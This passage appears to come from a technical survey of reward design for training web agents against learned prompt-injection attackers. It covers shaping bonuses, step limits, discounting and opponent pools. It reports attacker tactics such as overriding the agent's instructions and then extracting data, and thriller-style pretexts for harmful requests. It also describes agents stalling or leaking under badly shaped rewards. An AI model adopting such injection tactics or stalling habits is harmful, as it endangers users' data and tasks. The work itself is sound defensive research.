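where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The theorem states that, for a single learner in a Markov decision process, adding this bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. In tasks that end, the potential must be zero at the end. Any bonus that depends on the states and actions but lacks this form can change the best policy in some environment.

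The proof is easiest to see with $\gamma = 1$. The bonuses over an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$ add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, so every way of completing the task from the same start gets the same total adjustment. The ranking of policies therefore does not change.

Suppose the fares page has a potential of 0.3 and every other state has zero. The agent gains 0.3 when it opens the page and loses 0.3 when it leaves, including when it completes the booking. It earns a total of 1 whether it books directly or goes back to the search form and opens the fares page a second time before booking.

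Now suppose the agent gains 0.3 whenever it opens the fares page but loses nothing when it leaves. The direct booking earns 1.3 and the detour earns 1.6, so the best policy includes a pointless return to the search form. The two extra steps give the attacker two more chances to cause a leak.

The bonuses covered by the theorem would not help ARLAS or DMAST learn from a group of equal failures. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so a potential-based bonus changes their totals by the same amount, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. Any bonus that lets whole-episode GRPO learn from 16 equal failures must change how those finished episodes compare with each other, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. The progress rewards in *ProCredit* do not cancel in this way because the agent keeps them when the episode ends.

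With a method such as PPO, a potential-based bonus can still help early in training, before the critic has learned that the agent will lose the bonus later. Once the critic predicts this correctly, the bonus no longer affects the advantages.

### How much the added rewards can distort

None of the rewards added in CoER, AutoInject and AdvGRPO is potential-based, but some can do more damage than others. If the total bonus in an episode always lies between 0 and $b$, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus earns at most $b$ less reward than the best possible, because no policy can gain more than $b$ from the bonus.

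For CoER, $b$ is 0.05, so the bonus could lower the attacker's success rate by at most five percentage points. It might do this by discouraging useful silence. Suppose that leaving the first slot empty and attacking only at the second succeeds 4% of the time, while attacking at both succeeds 2% of the time. Silence forfeits the bonus, so it earns 0.04 on average, while attacking twice earns 0.069. If the success rates were 50% and 40%, silence would earn more. The bonus therefore matters mainly when the attacker is weak or the options have similar success rates.

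This limit offers no protection at AutoInject's early weight of 0.8, because a successful attack is worth only 0.7. At the final weight of 0.1, the distortion is worth at most 14 percentage points of attack success. The risk is also smaller than it appears from these numbers, because AutoInject needs only one working attack against one task. It stops as soon as an attack succeeds without disrupting the user's task, so a misleading score mostly slows the search.

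AdvGRPO has no comparable limit, because normalisation rescales its scores in every group. The attack score for each turn gives the attacker little credit for a message that is refused but makes a later one more effective. The judge partly corrects for this by rating the attacker's messages as a series, including how well they build on each other. AdvGRPO's attacker also settled on a narrow range of approaches, which reduces what the defender can learn from it.

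### Shaping when the opponent also learns

The theorem assumes one learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed. An attacker with frozen weights counts as part of that environment, so a potential-based bonus doesn't change which of the agent's responses to it are best. Since this holds for any fixed opponent, the bonus also leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged.

During joint training, however, each update to the attacker changes the agent's environment. A bonus may affect which attacks the attacker discovers first, and therefore which defences the agent learns and which attacks the attacker tries next. Two training runs could end with different behaviour even though their bonuses preserve the same equilibria. A best response to the current attacker is also not necessarily a robust policy, because being vulnerable to attacks that this attacker never uses doesn't reduce the agent's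 reward.

A potential can also go out of date. A designer might set it to the estimated chance of a safe booking from each page. If the attacker then learns to exploit the fares page, the estimate for that page becomes too high. The bonuses still cancel over the episode, but if the critic's estimates have not yet adjusted, training may reinforce opening that page.

Distorting the attacker's reward is usually less serious than distorting the agent's, because the attacker exists only to give the agent useful practice. CoER's format bonus may make the attacker succeed slightly less often by discouraging silence, but it gives the agent more planted passages to resist. A similar bonus for the agent, such as the one for reopening the fares page, would teach it a habit that it would keep when working for real users.

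## Step limits and episodes that run out of time

An attempt at the flight booking terminates when the agent settles the outcome by completing the booking, giving up, or typing the user's email address into a planted field. It is truncated when the agent runs out of steps or tokens with the booking half made and no data disclosed. The designers of the training software choose this limit, often to save computation. Because a truncated episode has no final result to score, they also have to decide what value to assign to the unfinished state.

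### How the training systems score a timeout

ARLAS and DMAST limit episodes to five steps and treat a timeout as a failure, which gives both sides a reward of −1. An agent that was one click from confirming a booking therefore gets the same reward as one that spent all five steps reloading the page.

CoER allows much longer episodes. Zhang and colleagues give the agent up to 20 turns of at most 8,192 tokens each, and the attacker up to 3,072 tokens per passage. Their settings also list 16,384 response tokens for the agent. If that figure covers a whole episode, the agent would average only 819 tokens per turn over 20 turns, and an agent that reasons at length would run out of tokens before turns.

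CoER has no separate reward for timeouts. When the budget runs out, the two verifiers judge the run as they would after any other ending, so an agent that has bought the ticket but not yet written its closing message can still earn 1.0. The advantage calculation also treats the limit as a real ending. It sets the predicted value after the agent's last token to zero, so the agent gets no credit for what it might have done with more turns.

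CoER's task check is pass/fail, so a nearly complete purchase earns no more than one that never started. Ma and colleagues stop ProCredit's attempts on AppWorld after 50 turns, but its progress rewards still distinguish a nearly finished attempt from one that never started.

### A seven-step task under a five-step limit

Suppose the booking takes seven steps. The agent enters the departure city, the destination and the date, runs the search, adds the $300 flight, declines a seat upgrade and confirms. Under a five-step limit, no attempt can reach the confirmation. If 6 of 16 attempts leak and the other 10 run out of steps, the GRPO formula gives these advantages:

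| How the episode ends | Episodes | Agent, ARLAS payoffs | Attacker, ARLAS payoffs | Agent, CoER payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 6 | 0 | +1.29 | −1.29 |
| Out of steps | 10 | 0 | −0.77 | +0.77 |

Under the ARLAS payoffs, only the attacker learns from this group, so the agent must rely on whatever resistance it learns on shorter tasks.

CoER's payoffs would make the leaks less likely. They would also make everything the agent did in the ten timeouts more likely, whether it took five correct steps or clicked at random, so the agent would learn to keep the email address private but not how to book the flight.

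The ARLAS filter for impossible tasks would probably remove a task that always takes seven steps, so the limit can do more harm on a task that takes four steps when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a planted link leads the agent to a fake support page. The agent recognises the page as irrelevant, goes back and resumes the booking. The detour adds two steps, so the agent needs six and runs out of time. It receives −1, the same as if it had typed the password into the fake page. It still has a reason to avoid the link, but no reward for recovering. Rereading a page or checking a form before submitting it also takes steps, so a tight limit can discourage some of the caution that adversarial training is supposed to produce.

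### Estimating the unfinished remainder

If the limit exists only to save computation, a real user's agent would carry on past it. The reward for a truncated episode should then approximate what the agent would have earned by continuing. A critic can supply this estimate, because it already predicts the final reward from each point in the episode. Let $s_N$ be the agent's situation before its last token and $s_{N+1}$ the situation in which the software stops it. In the last term of the advantage calculation, the critic's prediction for $s_{N+1}$ then takes the place of the payoff:

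$$\delta_N = \gamma V(s_{N+1}) - V(s_N)$$

Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 after five correct steps of the booking and −0.3 after five pointless clicks. With $\gamma = 1$, the two attempts then count as 0.6 and −0.3 instead of −1 each, so training can favour the one that was nearly finished.

The critic needs evidence about what happens after the limit. If every attempt stops at five steps, no seven-step booking succeeds in training, and the critic can estimate the value of the seat-upgrade page only from shorter tasks that include a similar page. Starting some episodes partway through the booking would give it real outcomes to learn from. With an attacker present, the estimate must also include the risk of a leak at steps six and seven, and the estimate becomes less accurate as the attacker improves.

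An agent that loops endlessly between two pages never reaches a real ending, so the critic's only target is its own prediction at the next cut-off. With $\gamma = 1$, any constant prediction fits, so training does not correct one that is too optimistic. With $\gamma$ below 1, the prediction shrinks towards 0. Under CoER's payoffs, 0 is better than the −0.2 for a harmless failure, so an agent that could not finish the task would do better by looping forever than by giving up. A designer who uses value estimates would therefore also need a small penalty for each step, or a deadline that counts as a real failure.

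GRPO has no critic, so ARLAS and DMAST would have to add one to use this method. CoER has critics but uses the verified result at the limit. This is reasonable with 20 turns, because many tasks will be finished by then and a verified result cannot be too optimistic, as a prediction can.

### Telling the agent how much time is left

Some step limits are real, such as when a company stops paying for an agent's calls after a certain number. The value of a page then depends on how many steps remain. In the seven-step booking, the seat-upgrade page is worth a lot with two steps left but nothing with one. If the agent doesn't know how many steps remain, it may earn +1 in one episode and −1 in another for the same action on the same page, and it learns from a mixture of the two. Adding the number of remaining steps to its input removes this ambiguity, and helps a critic for the same reason.

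The sample agent prompts in Wang et al. and Liu et al. contain no step counter. The DMAST agent could still work out how many steps remain, because its input includes a history of its actions and every training episode has the same limit. The attacker sees that history too, so it could learn to recognise its last chance to attack. In CoER's formal model, the remaining budget is part of the game's state, but neither player sees the whole state. The attacker cannot see injection slots that the agent has not yet reached, so it cannot know whether it will have another opportunity.

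What an agent learns from seeing how many steps remain depends on the rewards. If it has one step left and needs two, CoER's rewards give it a clear reason to protect the user's data, because a leak earns a lower reward than a timeout. ARLAS gives −1 for both, so its rewards provide no reason to be careful in that last step. An agent that cannot see how many steps remain will tend to stay cautious anyway, because it cannot tell the last step from the earlier ones where it learned caution, but one that can see may learn to act differently when it can no longer finish the task. Training would not push it towards a leak, but would not correct it if it became more likely to leak data in that step.

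### Dropping the attempts that time out

Another approach is to exclude overlong failed attempts from the update. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCPM-Explore*, train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer research questions by searching the web. They discard a failed attempt if it exceeds a set number of turns. They argue that the mistake could lie anywhere in a long attempt, so penalising every step would penalise many correct ones. They also exclude failures in which the model repeats itself until it reaches the token limit, and remove or neutralise failures caused by slow or broken tools.

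Their ablation supports filtering in general. Without the filters for extreme lengths, the model's performance got worse during reinforcement learning. The researchers also saw the variety of its outputs collapse when filtering was insufficient. But the ablation removed two rules at once, the one for long failures and another that excludes very short successes, so it does not show how much either contributed.

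Dropping an attempt has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero, the advantage of an attempt with exactly average reward. In the earlier group of 4 safe completions, 6 leaks and 6 harmless failures, each failure got −0.58 under the ARLAS payoffs. If those failures were timeouts and the software dropped them and calculated the average from the other 10 attempts, the safe completions would get +1.22, the leaks would get −0.82, and the timeouts would have no effect.

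This can leave an agent's habit of avoiding risky steps uncorrected. Suppose 10 attempts fill in a passenger form, where the agent might leak, and 6 click around until the time runs out. The advantages of the 10 attempts add up to zero, because GRPO subtracts their average reward from each, and the 6 that stall have no effect. Training therefore doesn't favor the form over stalling. The same would be true if 9 of the 10 attempts at the form had ended in safe bookings. An agent that has started to stall whenever a page looks dangerous can keep doing so without penalty, and its leak rate will look very good.

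The result depends on when the software drops the timeouts. If it counts them as −1 in the average and drops them only afterwards, the 10 attempts at the form get an average advantage of +0.35. The update then makes trying more likely relative to stalling, even though it excludes the stalled attempts.

The filter in *AgentCPM-Explore* applies only to failures, so a long attempt stays in the training data if it succeeds. Training can therefore reward persistence but does not penalize it. This may suit a research agent that has to search many pages for an answer, but an agent under attack may encounter planted text on each additional page.

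In adversarial training, dropping timed-out episodes could also let leaks go unpenalized. A CoER agent carries on after a successful attack, so it might disclose a passcode and then run out of turns. The software could avoid this problem by dropping a timed-out episode only if the attack verifier has found no compromise. Dropping timeouts would also remove the −1 that the ARLAS attacker gets for stalling the agent until it times out, which would make delay a safer tactic for the attacker.

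Zhang and colleagues do exclude unfinished attempts from the demonstrations that the agent imitates at the end of CoER's training. They keep only attempts in which a stronger model completed the task safely and gave a final answer, with at most 15 turns and at most two repeated tool calls. This exclusion does not encourage stalling, because imitation raises the probability only of the examples that remain. However, the agent sees no demonstration longer than 15 turns, although its limit is 20.

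### Penalties for slow successes

Under a hard step limit, one extra step can turn success into failure. With ARLAS's payoffs and a five-step limit, an agent earns +1 if it finishes a booking at step five and −1 if it would have needed a sixth step. A gradual length penalty starts before the limit and grows towards it, so the agent has a reason to speed up before it starts to fail.

DMAST has such a penalty, but only for successful episodes. Liu and colleagues list a "cosine length penalty" with a coefficient of 0.1, a start ratio of 0.75 and an end ratio of 1.0. The penalty probably starts at 75% of the maximum length and reaches 0.1 at the limit, but the list of settings gives no formula and does not say whether length means steps or tokens. If length means steps, and the penalty rises along half a cosine wave, a success earns 1.00 in three steps, 0.99 in four and 0.90 in five. An agent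 that needs a sixth step still gets −1, compared with 0.90 for succeeding in five.

Restricting the penalty to successes avoids an incentive to leak early. If it also applied to failures, an agent that could not finish the task would get −1 for leaking at the first step and −1.1 for lasting until the fifth. Since a leak ends the episode at once, the agent would learn to leak quickly on the tasks it found hardest.

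GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a penalty of 0.1 can affect the advantages as much as the two-point difference between a safe booking and a leak. If all 16 attempts succeed, 8 in three steps and 8 in five, the fast ones get an advantage of +1 and the slow ones −1, the same as safe bookings and leaks would get in a group with 8 of each. The rescaling also removes the gradual shape of the penalty. If the slow attempts took four steps instead of five, the difference in reward would be only 0.01, but the advantages would still be almost exactly +1 and −1.

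The penalty matters much less in a group that contains failures. With 2 fast successes, 2 five-step successes and 12 leaks, the successes get +1.79 and +1.67. The agent therefore learns mainly about safety and success while it still fails often, and learns only about speed once it always succeeds. Speed helps safety somewhat in DMAST, because the attacker gets a new try at every step. But the pressure to finish quickly could also teach the agent to act before it has read the whole page.

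The settings don't specify whether a leak counts as a successful episode for the attacker. If it does, the attacker also earns slightly more for a quick leak than for a slow one, and has less reason to develop an attack that takes several steps.

### Discounting as a tax on length

Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ for each turn that passes before it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a final reward of 1, the first step gets credit of 0.81 in a five-step booking, 0.74 in a seven-step booking, and 0.18 in a task that takes 34 turns.

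Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax" and prove its exact size. Suppose a method gives each turn credit for the discounted rewards that follow it, and the agent inserts one more turn that changes nothing in the environment. Every reward after that point arrives one turn later, so each earlier turn loses a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its credit from those rewards. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the loss is 5% for each added turn, whether the agent read a warning or clicked on a blank part of the page.

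They then trained ProCredit with and without discounting. Without discounting, the agents completed 71.5%, 78.2% and 78.7% of the standard AppWorld test tasks, from the smallest model to the largest. With $\gamma = 0.95$, they completed 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1%. The drop grew from 3 points to 13.6 as the models got larger. GiGPO, another turn-level method, also did worse with discounting at the two larger sizes. Its largest model fell from 74.4% to 57.0%.

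The discounted agents took fewer turns, and most of the successes they lost were on harder tasks. The table gives the results by difficulty for the two smaller models.

| Model | Tasks | Turns, no discount | Success, no discount | Turns, $\gamma = 0.95$ | Success, $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Easy | 18.4 | 93.3% | 15.5 | 92.6% |
| 4 billion | Medium | 23.9 | 73.8% | 20.2 | 69.0% |
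| 4 billion | Hard | 33.7 | 20.2% | 29.3 | 17.9% |
| 9 billion | Easy | 16.4 | 95.2% | 14.0 | 88.6% |
| 9 billion | Medium | 21.5 | 78.7% | 18.0 | 64.8% |
| 9 billion | Hard | 31.2 | 19.4% | 24.1 | 9.8% |

With the 9-billion-parameter model, discounting cut success on hard tasks by half. Ma and colleagues describe the change on easy tasks as negligible, which is true for the smaller model, but the larger model's success fell by 6.6 points. They attribute the drop on hard tasks to the discounted agents learning to leave out steps that those tasks required.

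The training data show that discounting created the pressure toward shorter attempts. Among groups in which every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of groups with discounting. When the researchers recalculated credit for the same attempts without discounting, that share fell to between 5% and 16%.

One variant applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt succeeded. This is the closest available evidence on a rule like DMAST's, which also rewards speed only among successes. The smallest model reached 71.7%, about the same as without discounting. The two larger ones reached 73.6% and 74.3%, more than 4 points below their undiscounted results. A preference for speed can therefore reduce success even when it applies only to successful attempts. The comparison with DMAST is loose because the AppWorld agents had up to 50 turns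 and a discount affects every turn, whereas DMAST's penalty probably affects only episodes close to its five-step limit.

In adversarial training, discounting would shrink later penalties as well as later rewards. Under the ARLAS payoffs, a leak at the first step would give that step the full −1, but a timeout four steps later would give it only −0.81. The agent would therefore have a small reason, absent without discounting, to keep going on a hopeless task and to leak late rather than early. The attacker would earn more from immediate leaks. A passage at the first turn that set up a leak at the twentieth would receive credit of only 0.38. ARLAS, DMAST and CoER do not use discounting, so their payoffs alone do not favour fast attacks over slow ones that finish within the limit.

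### Raising the limit during training

A fixed step limit may be too short for a skilled agent and too long for a beginner. *Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises the limit in stages as it trains a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions that involve images and web pages. By the end of training, the agent can make up to 75 rounds of tool calls. The limit starts lower because an unskilled agent that has lost its way tends to use additional rounds to extend a failed search, which uses computation and adds little to what the agent can learn from the final reward.

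In the main run, scores rose as the round limit increased, and the agent generally made more tool calls in the later stages. Another run allowed 75 rounds from the start. Its early test scores were close to those of a run with a 25-round limit, so the extra rounds helped little at first, and its scores later declined.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the step limit. A stronger model guided the agent throughout the fixed 75-round run, but only during a short warm-up in the main run. The main run's last test also allowed 75 rounds, so part of the final improvement may come from the extra time in that test. The results are consistent with the argument for starting with a short limit, but measuring the benefit would require two runs that differ only in the limit.

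Raising the step limit also gives an attacker more chances in ARLAS, where every extra step allows another try. If each try had a 10% chance of causing a leak, the risk would be 41% over five steps, 65% over ten and 88% over twenty. A longer limit would make the task easier to finish but harder to finish without a leak. In CoER, each task has a fixed set of injection slots, so more turns lead to more attacks only if the agent reaches more slots. A designer could therefore give the agent more time first and add more slots later.

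### Which rules have faced an attacker

Among these systems, only ARLAS, DMAST and CoER train with an attacker, and their main experiments do not compare different rules for the step limit.

| Rule | System | Attacker present | Comparison with another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score a timeout as a failure | ARLAS, DMAST | Yes | None |
| Check the final state at the limit | CoER | Yes | None |
| Penalise slow successes | DMAST | Yes | None |
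| Discount later rewards | ProCredit | No | Same method without discounting |
| Drop long failures | AgentCPM-Explore | No | Removed together with another filter |
| Raise the limit in stages | Long-MDR | No | One run that also differed in other ways |

All three adversarial systems produced agents that leaked less than the untrained models, so none of their rules prevents learning. It is unknown how many leaks or failures result from the choice of rule. The table omits value estimates at the limit and a visible clock because no test of either is reported for any of the three systems. The most informative missing experiment would train the same agent against the same attacker with a timeout worth −1 in one run and −0.2 in another, then count leaks on the tasks the agent cannot finish. It would also take fairly little compute.

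### Slow attacks that a short limit hides

An attack that needs six steps earns the ARLAS or DMAST attacker a reward of −1, the same as writing nothing useful. Training therefore never reinforces such attacks, and the agent never practises against them. A low leak rate in these systems is evidence that the agent resists attacks that work within five steps.

Five steps are enough for a simple multi-step attack. Liu and colleagues found that DMAST's trained attacker sometimes coordinated consecutive steps, first overriding the agent's instructions and then using the confusion to obtain data. The software removes each alteration before the next step, but the agent's input includes its own earlier reasoning, so a false belief can remain after the text that caused it is gone. With more steps, an attacker could spread the deception over many pages that each looked harmless.

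CoER's longer episodes let Zhang and colleagues measure how much an attacker gains from repeated tries. They limited the number of passages that one trained attacker could insert in an episode. The figures are attack success rates on the same 1,187 cases.

| Agent | One passage | Two | Three | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.6% | 37.2% | 39.3% | 42.1% |
| CoER before the final imitation stage | 14.2% | 20.2% | 23.3% | 27.5% |
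| Finished CoER agent | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A test with a single passage would have missed almost half of the successful attacks on the partly trained agent. It would also have overstated the effect of adversarial training, because the partly trained agent's attack success rate would have been half the untrained agent's, compared with about a third lower in the uncapped test. The finished agent resisted nearly every attack at all four settings, so more passages do not always help this attacker.

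Some of the attacker's gain comes from watching the agent. With up to three passages per episode, it succeeded against the untrained agent in 38.8% of cases when it could see the agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts, and in 29.6% when it could see neither. An attack that depends on feedback needs time for a first attempt, a response and a revision, and a short step limit cuts this process off.

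Attacks on the untrained and partly trained agents also succeeded more often on longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues grouped the same cases by how many tool calls the untrained agent had made on each task when nobody was attacking it. Attacks on that agent succeeded in 24.9% of cases with three calls or fewer, 48.6% with four to seven, and 55.6% with eight or more. For the partly trained agent, the rate rose from 11.9% in the shortest group to 39.7% in the longest. Attacks on the finished agent succeeded in at most 0.5% of cases in every group, but it safely completed 84.5% of cases in the shortest group and 54.3% in the longest.

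Longer tasks may also be harder or give the attacker more openings, so these differences do not prove that length itself causes leaks. About a third of the cases (385 of 1,187) involved eight or more calls. The untrained agent was most likely to be compromised in these cases, and a five-step limit would have cut off most or all of them before the agent could finish.

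## Training against opponents that keep changing

The payoff table stays the same throughout training, but how often the agent can earn +1 depends on the attacker it faces. If both sides improve at the same pace, their average rewards barely change, so both can be improving even when the training curve is flat.

An agent's average reward can fall even while the agent improves, because its opponents also become harder to resist. In one CoER training run, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent's average reward fell from 0.302 in the first quarter to 0.186 in the last, while the attacker's rose from 0.192 to 0.259. But against an attacker with frozen weights, the agent from the end of adversarial training completed 54.8% of cases safely, compared with 39.6% for the untrained model.

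### Forgetting an old attack

A flat curve can also mean that the attacker and the agent are cycling through the same strategies. Suppose the attacker begins with attack A, a fake support form. The agent learns to ignore such forms, so the attacker switches to attack B, a false login error. The agent now trains only on episodes that contain B, so an update that helps against B can undo what it learned about A without lowering its reward. Once the agent has forgotten how to resist A, the attack works again and the attacker goes back to it.

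Wang and colleagues use this example to argue against always pairing the latest agent with the latest attacker. They describe the cycle as a risk but do not report observing one in training. The same problem can occur in simpler games such as rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to some other move. Czempin and Gleave (2022) note in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, citing earlier work, that a player that trains only against its latest self can cycle through the moves forever.

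Training against an opponent pool, a set of saved earlier versions of one side, penalises forgetting. Suppose a fifth of the agent's episodes still use an old attacker that relies on A. If the agent forgets its defence against A and 40% of those episodes end in leaks instead of safe bookings, its average reward under the ARLAS payoffs falls by 0.16, and training pushes it to relearn the defence.

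### Which opponents each side meets

The four systems choose opponents differently.

| System | The agent trains against | The attacker trains against |
|---|---|---|
| ARLAS | Every attacker so far, equally often | The latest agent |
| DMAST | Mostly the latest attacker, with recent ones favoured among the rest | The latest agent |
| CoER | The latest attacker, a few past ones and fixed templates | The latest agent and a few past ones |
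| GPT-Red | The current attacker | Many different models |

Wang and colleagues took the idea of a pool from Rosin and Belew's 1997 work on competitive evolution. Drawing evenly from all past attackers gives old ones a lot of weight. In the 15th round, the newest attacker supplies only one-fifteenth of the agent's episodes. Over all 15 rounds, the first attacker supplies about 22%, because it is available in every round. This protects old defences well but gives the agent little practice against the newest attacks.

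Liu and colleagues give the latest DMAST attacker at least half of the groups in each round. Older attackers share the rest, with weights that shrink with age. The paper gives the decay factor as 0.7 but also says that each attacker gets about half the weight of the next newer one. In the tenth round, the oldest attacker would get about 0.9% of the groups with a factor of 0.7, or 0.1% with a factor of one half. With 48 groups per round, it would usually get none. The pool therefore guards against forgetting recent attacks but offers very little protection if the earliest ones return.

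In both systems, the attacker faces only the latest agent. Wang and colleagues argue that this leads the attacker to search for new attacks instead of repeating ones that work only on outdated agents.

CoER keeps a pool of up to four past attackers and another of up to four past agents. Of the episodes with an attack, 40% pair the latest attacker with the latest agent, 25% pair a past attacker with the latest agent, 25% pair the latest attacker with a past agent, and 10% use fixed templates. Only the latest versions learn. The software saves a candidate for each pool every 10 updates and checks whether to change the pool every 20. It scores candidates by their average reward across the seven task domains and favours those with high scores.

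Zhang and colleagues do not discuss one weakness of this selection. Once the agent has learned to resist a past attacker's tricks, that attacker will score badly and tend to drop out of the pool. If the agent later forgets the defence, the attacker is no longer there to expose the lapse, and the fixed templates can expose it only if they contain the same attack.

Wallace and colleagues train GPT-Red against many different models. Separately developed models may each fail differently, whereas past versions of one agent are likely to share weaknesses. Trial runs let GPT-Red adapt to the particular model it is attacking. Without this feedback, an attacker would have to use text that works reasonably well on all the models.

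### One attacker per group

GRPO compares attempts within a group, which is fair only if they are about equally difficult. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts at the flight booking face an early attacker that the agent always resists, and the other 8 face the latest attacker, which always wins. The rewards average 0, so every attempt against the early attacker gets an advantage of +1 and every attempt against the latest gets −1. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat mistakes it made against the early attacker and less likely to repeat correct steps it took against the latest one. If each attacker had its own group, the rewards within each group would be equal and every advantage would be 0.

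Mixing attackers in one group also hides useful differences. If the agent succeeds in 7 of 8 attempts against the early attacker and 1 of 8 against the latest, the one success against the latest attacker gets +1 in the mixed group, but would get +2.65 in a group containing only the attempts against that attacker. More than half of the variation in rewards in the mixed group comes from the choice of attacker, which the agent doesn't control.

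The choice of attacker does not depend on the agent's actions, so these errors roughly cancel over many groups, but they make each update noisier. Liu and colleagues therefore use the same attacker throughout a group. Wang and colleagues describe ARLAS as drawing an attacker separately for each episode, so by the 15th round a group of 16 episodes would contain about ten different attackers on average.

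Some of this noise remains even with a single attacker, because it writes different passages in different attempts. CoER's critic can adjust for how dangerous each passage looks, but before the first passage it has little evidence about which attacker is present.

### What the pools added

Zhang and colleagues trained each of four versions of CoER once and tested them before the final imitation stage. All the agents faced the same 1,187 adaptive attack cases. The last two columns show how often each version's attacker succeeded against two frozen agents, counting only episodes that reached an injection slot.

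| Past opponents | Safe completion | Attack success | Its attacker against the untrained agent | Its attacker against the CoER agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 28.5% | 57.4% | 27.4% |
| Past attackers only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 58.2% | 27.7% |
| Past agents only | 52.7% | 27.5% | 63.1% | 29.2% |
| Both | 54.1% | 26.4% | 65.7% | 29.8% |

The agent trained with both pools completed 28 more cases safely than the one trained with neither. This gain is small given that each agent came from a single training run, because another run of the same method might easily differ by as much. Repeating the evaluation with three random seeds gave 54.8% with both pools and 52.9% with neither, but it used the same trained agents, so it did not measure variation between training runs. Against fixed attacks, the two agents were about equal, at 70.0% and 70.6%.

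The pools had a larger effect on the attacker. Training against past agents raised its success rate against the untrained agent by several points, but using both pools raised its success rate against the trained CoER agent by only 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues argue for using only the latest agent, and these results fit their concern that an attacker trained against old agents improves mainly at beating old agents. The untrained agent is the kind of outdated opponent they had in mind.

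The four versions also differed in how much data each side could learn from. In the version with a pool of past agents only, half of the attacked episodes trained the latest agent, while in the version without pools, all of them did. The agent trained with the pool still did slightly better, so having fewer training episodes did not visibly hurt it.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma agents using ARLAS with and without the pool, then tested them on AgentDojo, which neither had seen in training. Attacks succeeded in 5.4% of cases with the pool, 6.6% without it, and 6.3% for the untrained model. These are averages over three seeds with standard errors of about 0.1 points, so the difference is unlikely to be noise from the seeds. Task success was also higher with the pool (25.8% against 23.5%), but that gap is less certain.

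The ARLAS paper concludes that training against a population is critical to robustness, but another result in the same table weakens this claim. The paper's adaptation of SPAG, an earlier method for training language models through adversarial games, also reached 5.4% without a pool. This shows that an agent could do equally well on this benchmark without one, though SPAG uses a different learning objective, so the pool may still have helped ARLAS. The case for the pool is stronger on unseen BrowserGym tasks, where the ARLAS agent leaked less than the alternatives, including SPAG, whichever attacker it faced.

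Wallace and colleagues report that early GPT-Red runs with a single agent often collapsed to a narrow class of attacks, and that adding many agents made the attacks more varied, but they give no figures for this comparison. In a related demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine frozen models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each model.

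### Do the attacks become more varied?

Wang and colleagues report that attacks became more varied during training, as do Liu and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO's attackers narrowed to a few approaches. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the papers measured.

For ARLAS, Wang and colleagues converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average distance between pairs. After each stage of training, they included the attacks from every attacker so far. This average can rise even if each new attacker is less varied than the last. Suppose the first attacker's attacks are 0.3 apart on average and the second's only 0.1, but attacks from different attackers are 0.5 apart. With equal numbers from each, the combined average is

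$$\frac{0.3 + 0.1 + 2(0.5)}{4} = 0.35$$

which is higher than either attacker's own figure. In the extreme case, each of $k$ attackers repeats one attack and any two of these attacks are a distance $d$ apart. The average is then $d(1-1/k)$, which grows with every attacker added, although none of them has any variety.

The combined measure describes the attacks the ARLAS agent faces in training, because the agent trains against all the past attackers. It is evidence that the pool exposes the agent to more varied attacks over time, but not that any single attacker produces more varied attacks.

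Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring variety separately within each round. Over ten rounds, the share of distinct word sequences rose and the overlap between attacks fell. But these measures compare the wording of attacks written for different tasks. Early DMAST attacks were mostly generic requests for credentials, while later ones referred to the task on the page. An attacker that used the same trick everywhere but adapted the text to each task would therefore score as more varied.

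The DMAST attacker's instructions also include a technique drawn at random from a list of ten. The list does not change between rounds, so it alone cannot explain the rise, but it may prevent the attacker from settling on one approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest varying the attacker's instructions as a possible remedy for collapse, but say they did not try it.

The paper's controlled study trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker for 200 steps against a fixed model, GPT-4.1. It compared the eight attacks sampled for each harmful goal only with one another, so differences between goals could not inflate the measured variety. The attacker almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel and changed only the phrasing. A bonus for less predictable word choice reduced the overlap score from 0.42 to 0.30, but it also cut attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacks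 gained new settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but still relied on a fictional or professional pretext. A second method for keeping word choice unpredictable barely changed the variety.

Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute attackers' reliance on one approach to the reward, which gives an attacker no reason to look beyond an approach that works. A fixed target makes this worse because the same approach keeps working. In ARLAS and DMAST, the attacker faces an agent that learns, so a successful attack becomes less effective over time.

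A learning opponent is probably not enough, however. The early GPT-Red runs that collapsed also trained the agent, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that narrow attacks limited what their jointly trained defender learned. An attacker may use one approach until the agent resists it and then move to the next. Its attacks would be narrow at any moment but varied over the whole run, which would produce the rise that Wang and colleagues measured. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-Red's training, where attack success dipped each time the agent learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another.

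Only DMAST reports measurements suggesting that a single attacker's attacks become more varied. Testing whether the attacker finds new strategies or only new wording would require repeating attacks on the same task, with and without the random techniques in the attacker's instructions, and sorting them by strategy.

### Playing saved versions against each other

To tell progress from cycling, researchers can save frozen copies of the agent and the attacker at intervals, then run every saved agent against every saved attacker on the same held-out tasks. The invented leak rates below compare a run that cycles with one that makes progress.

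| Attacker | Cycling: agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Progress: agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
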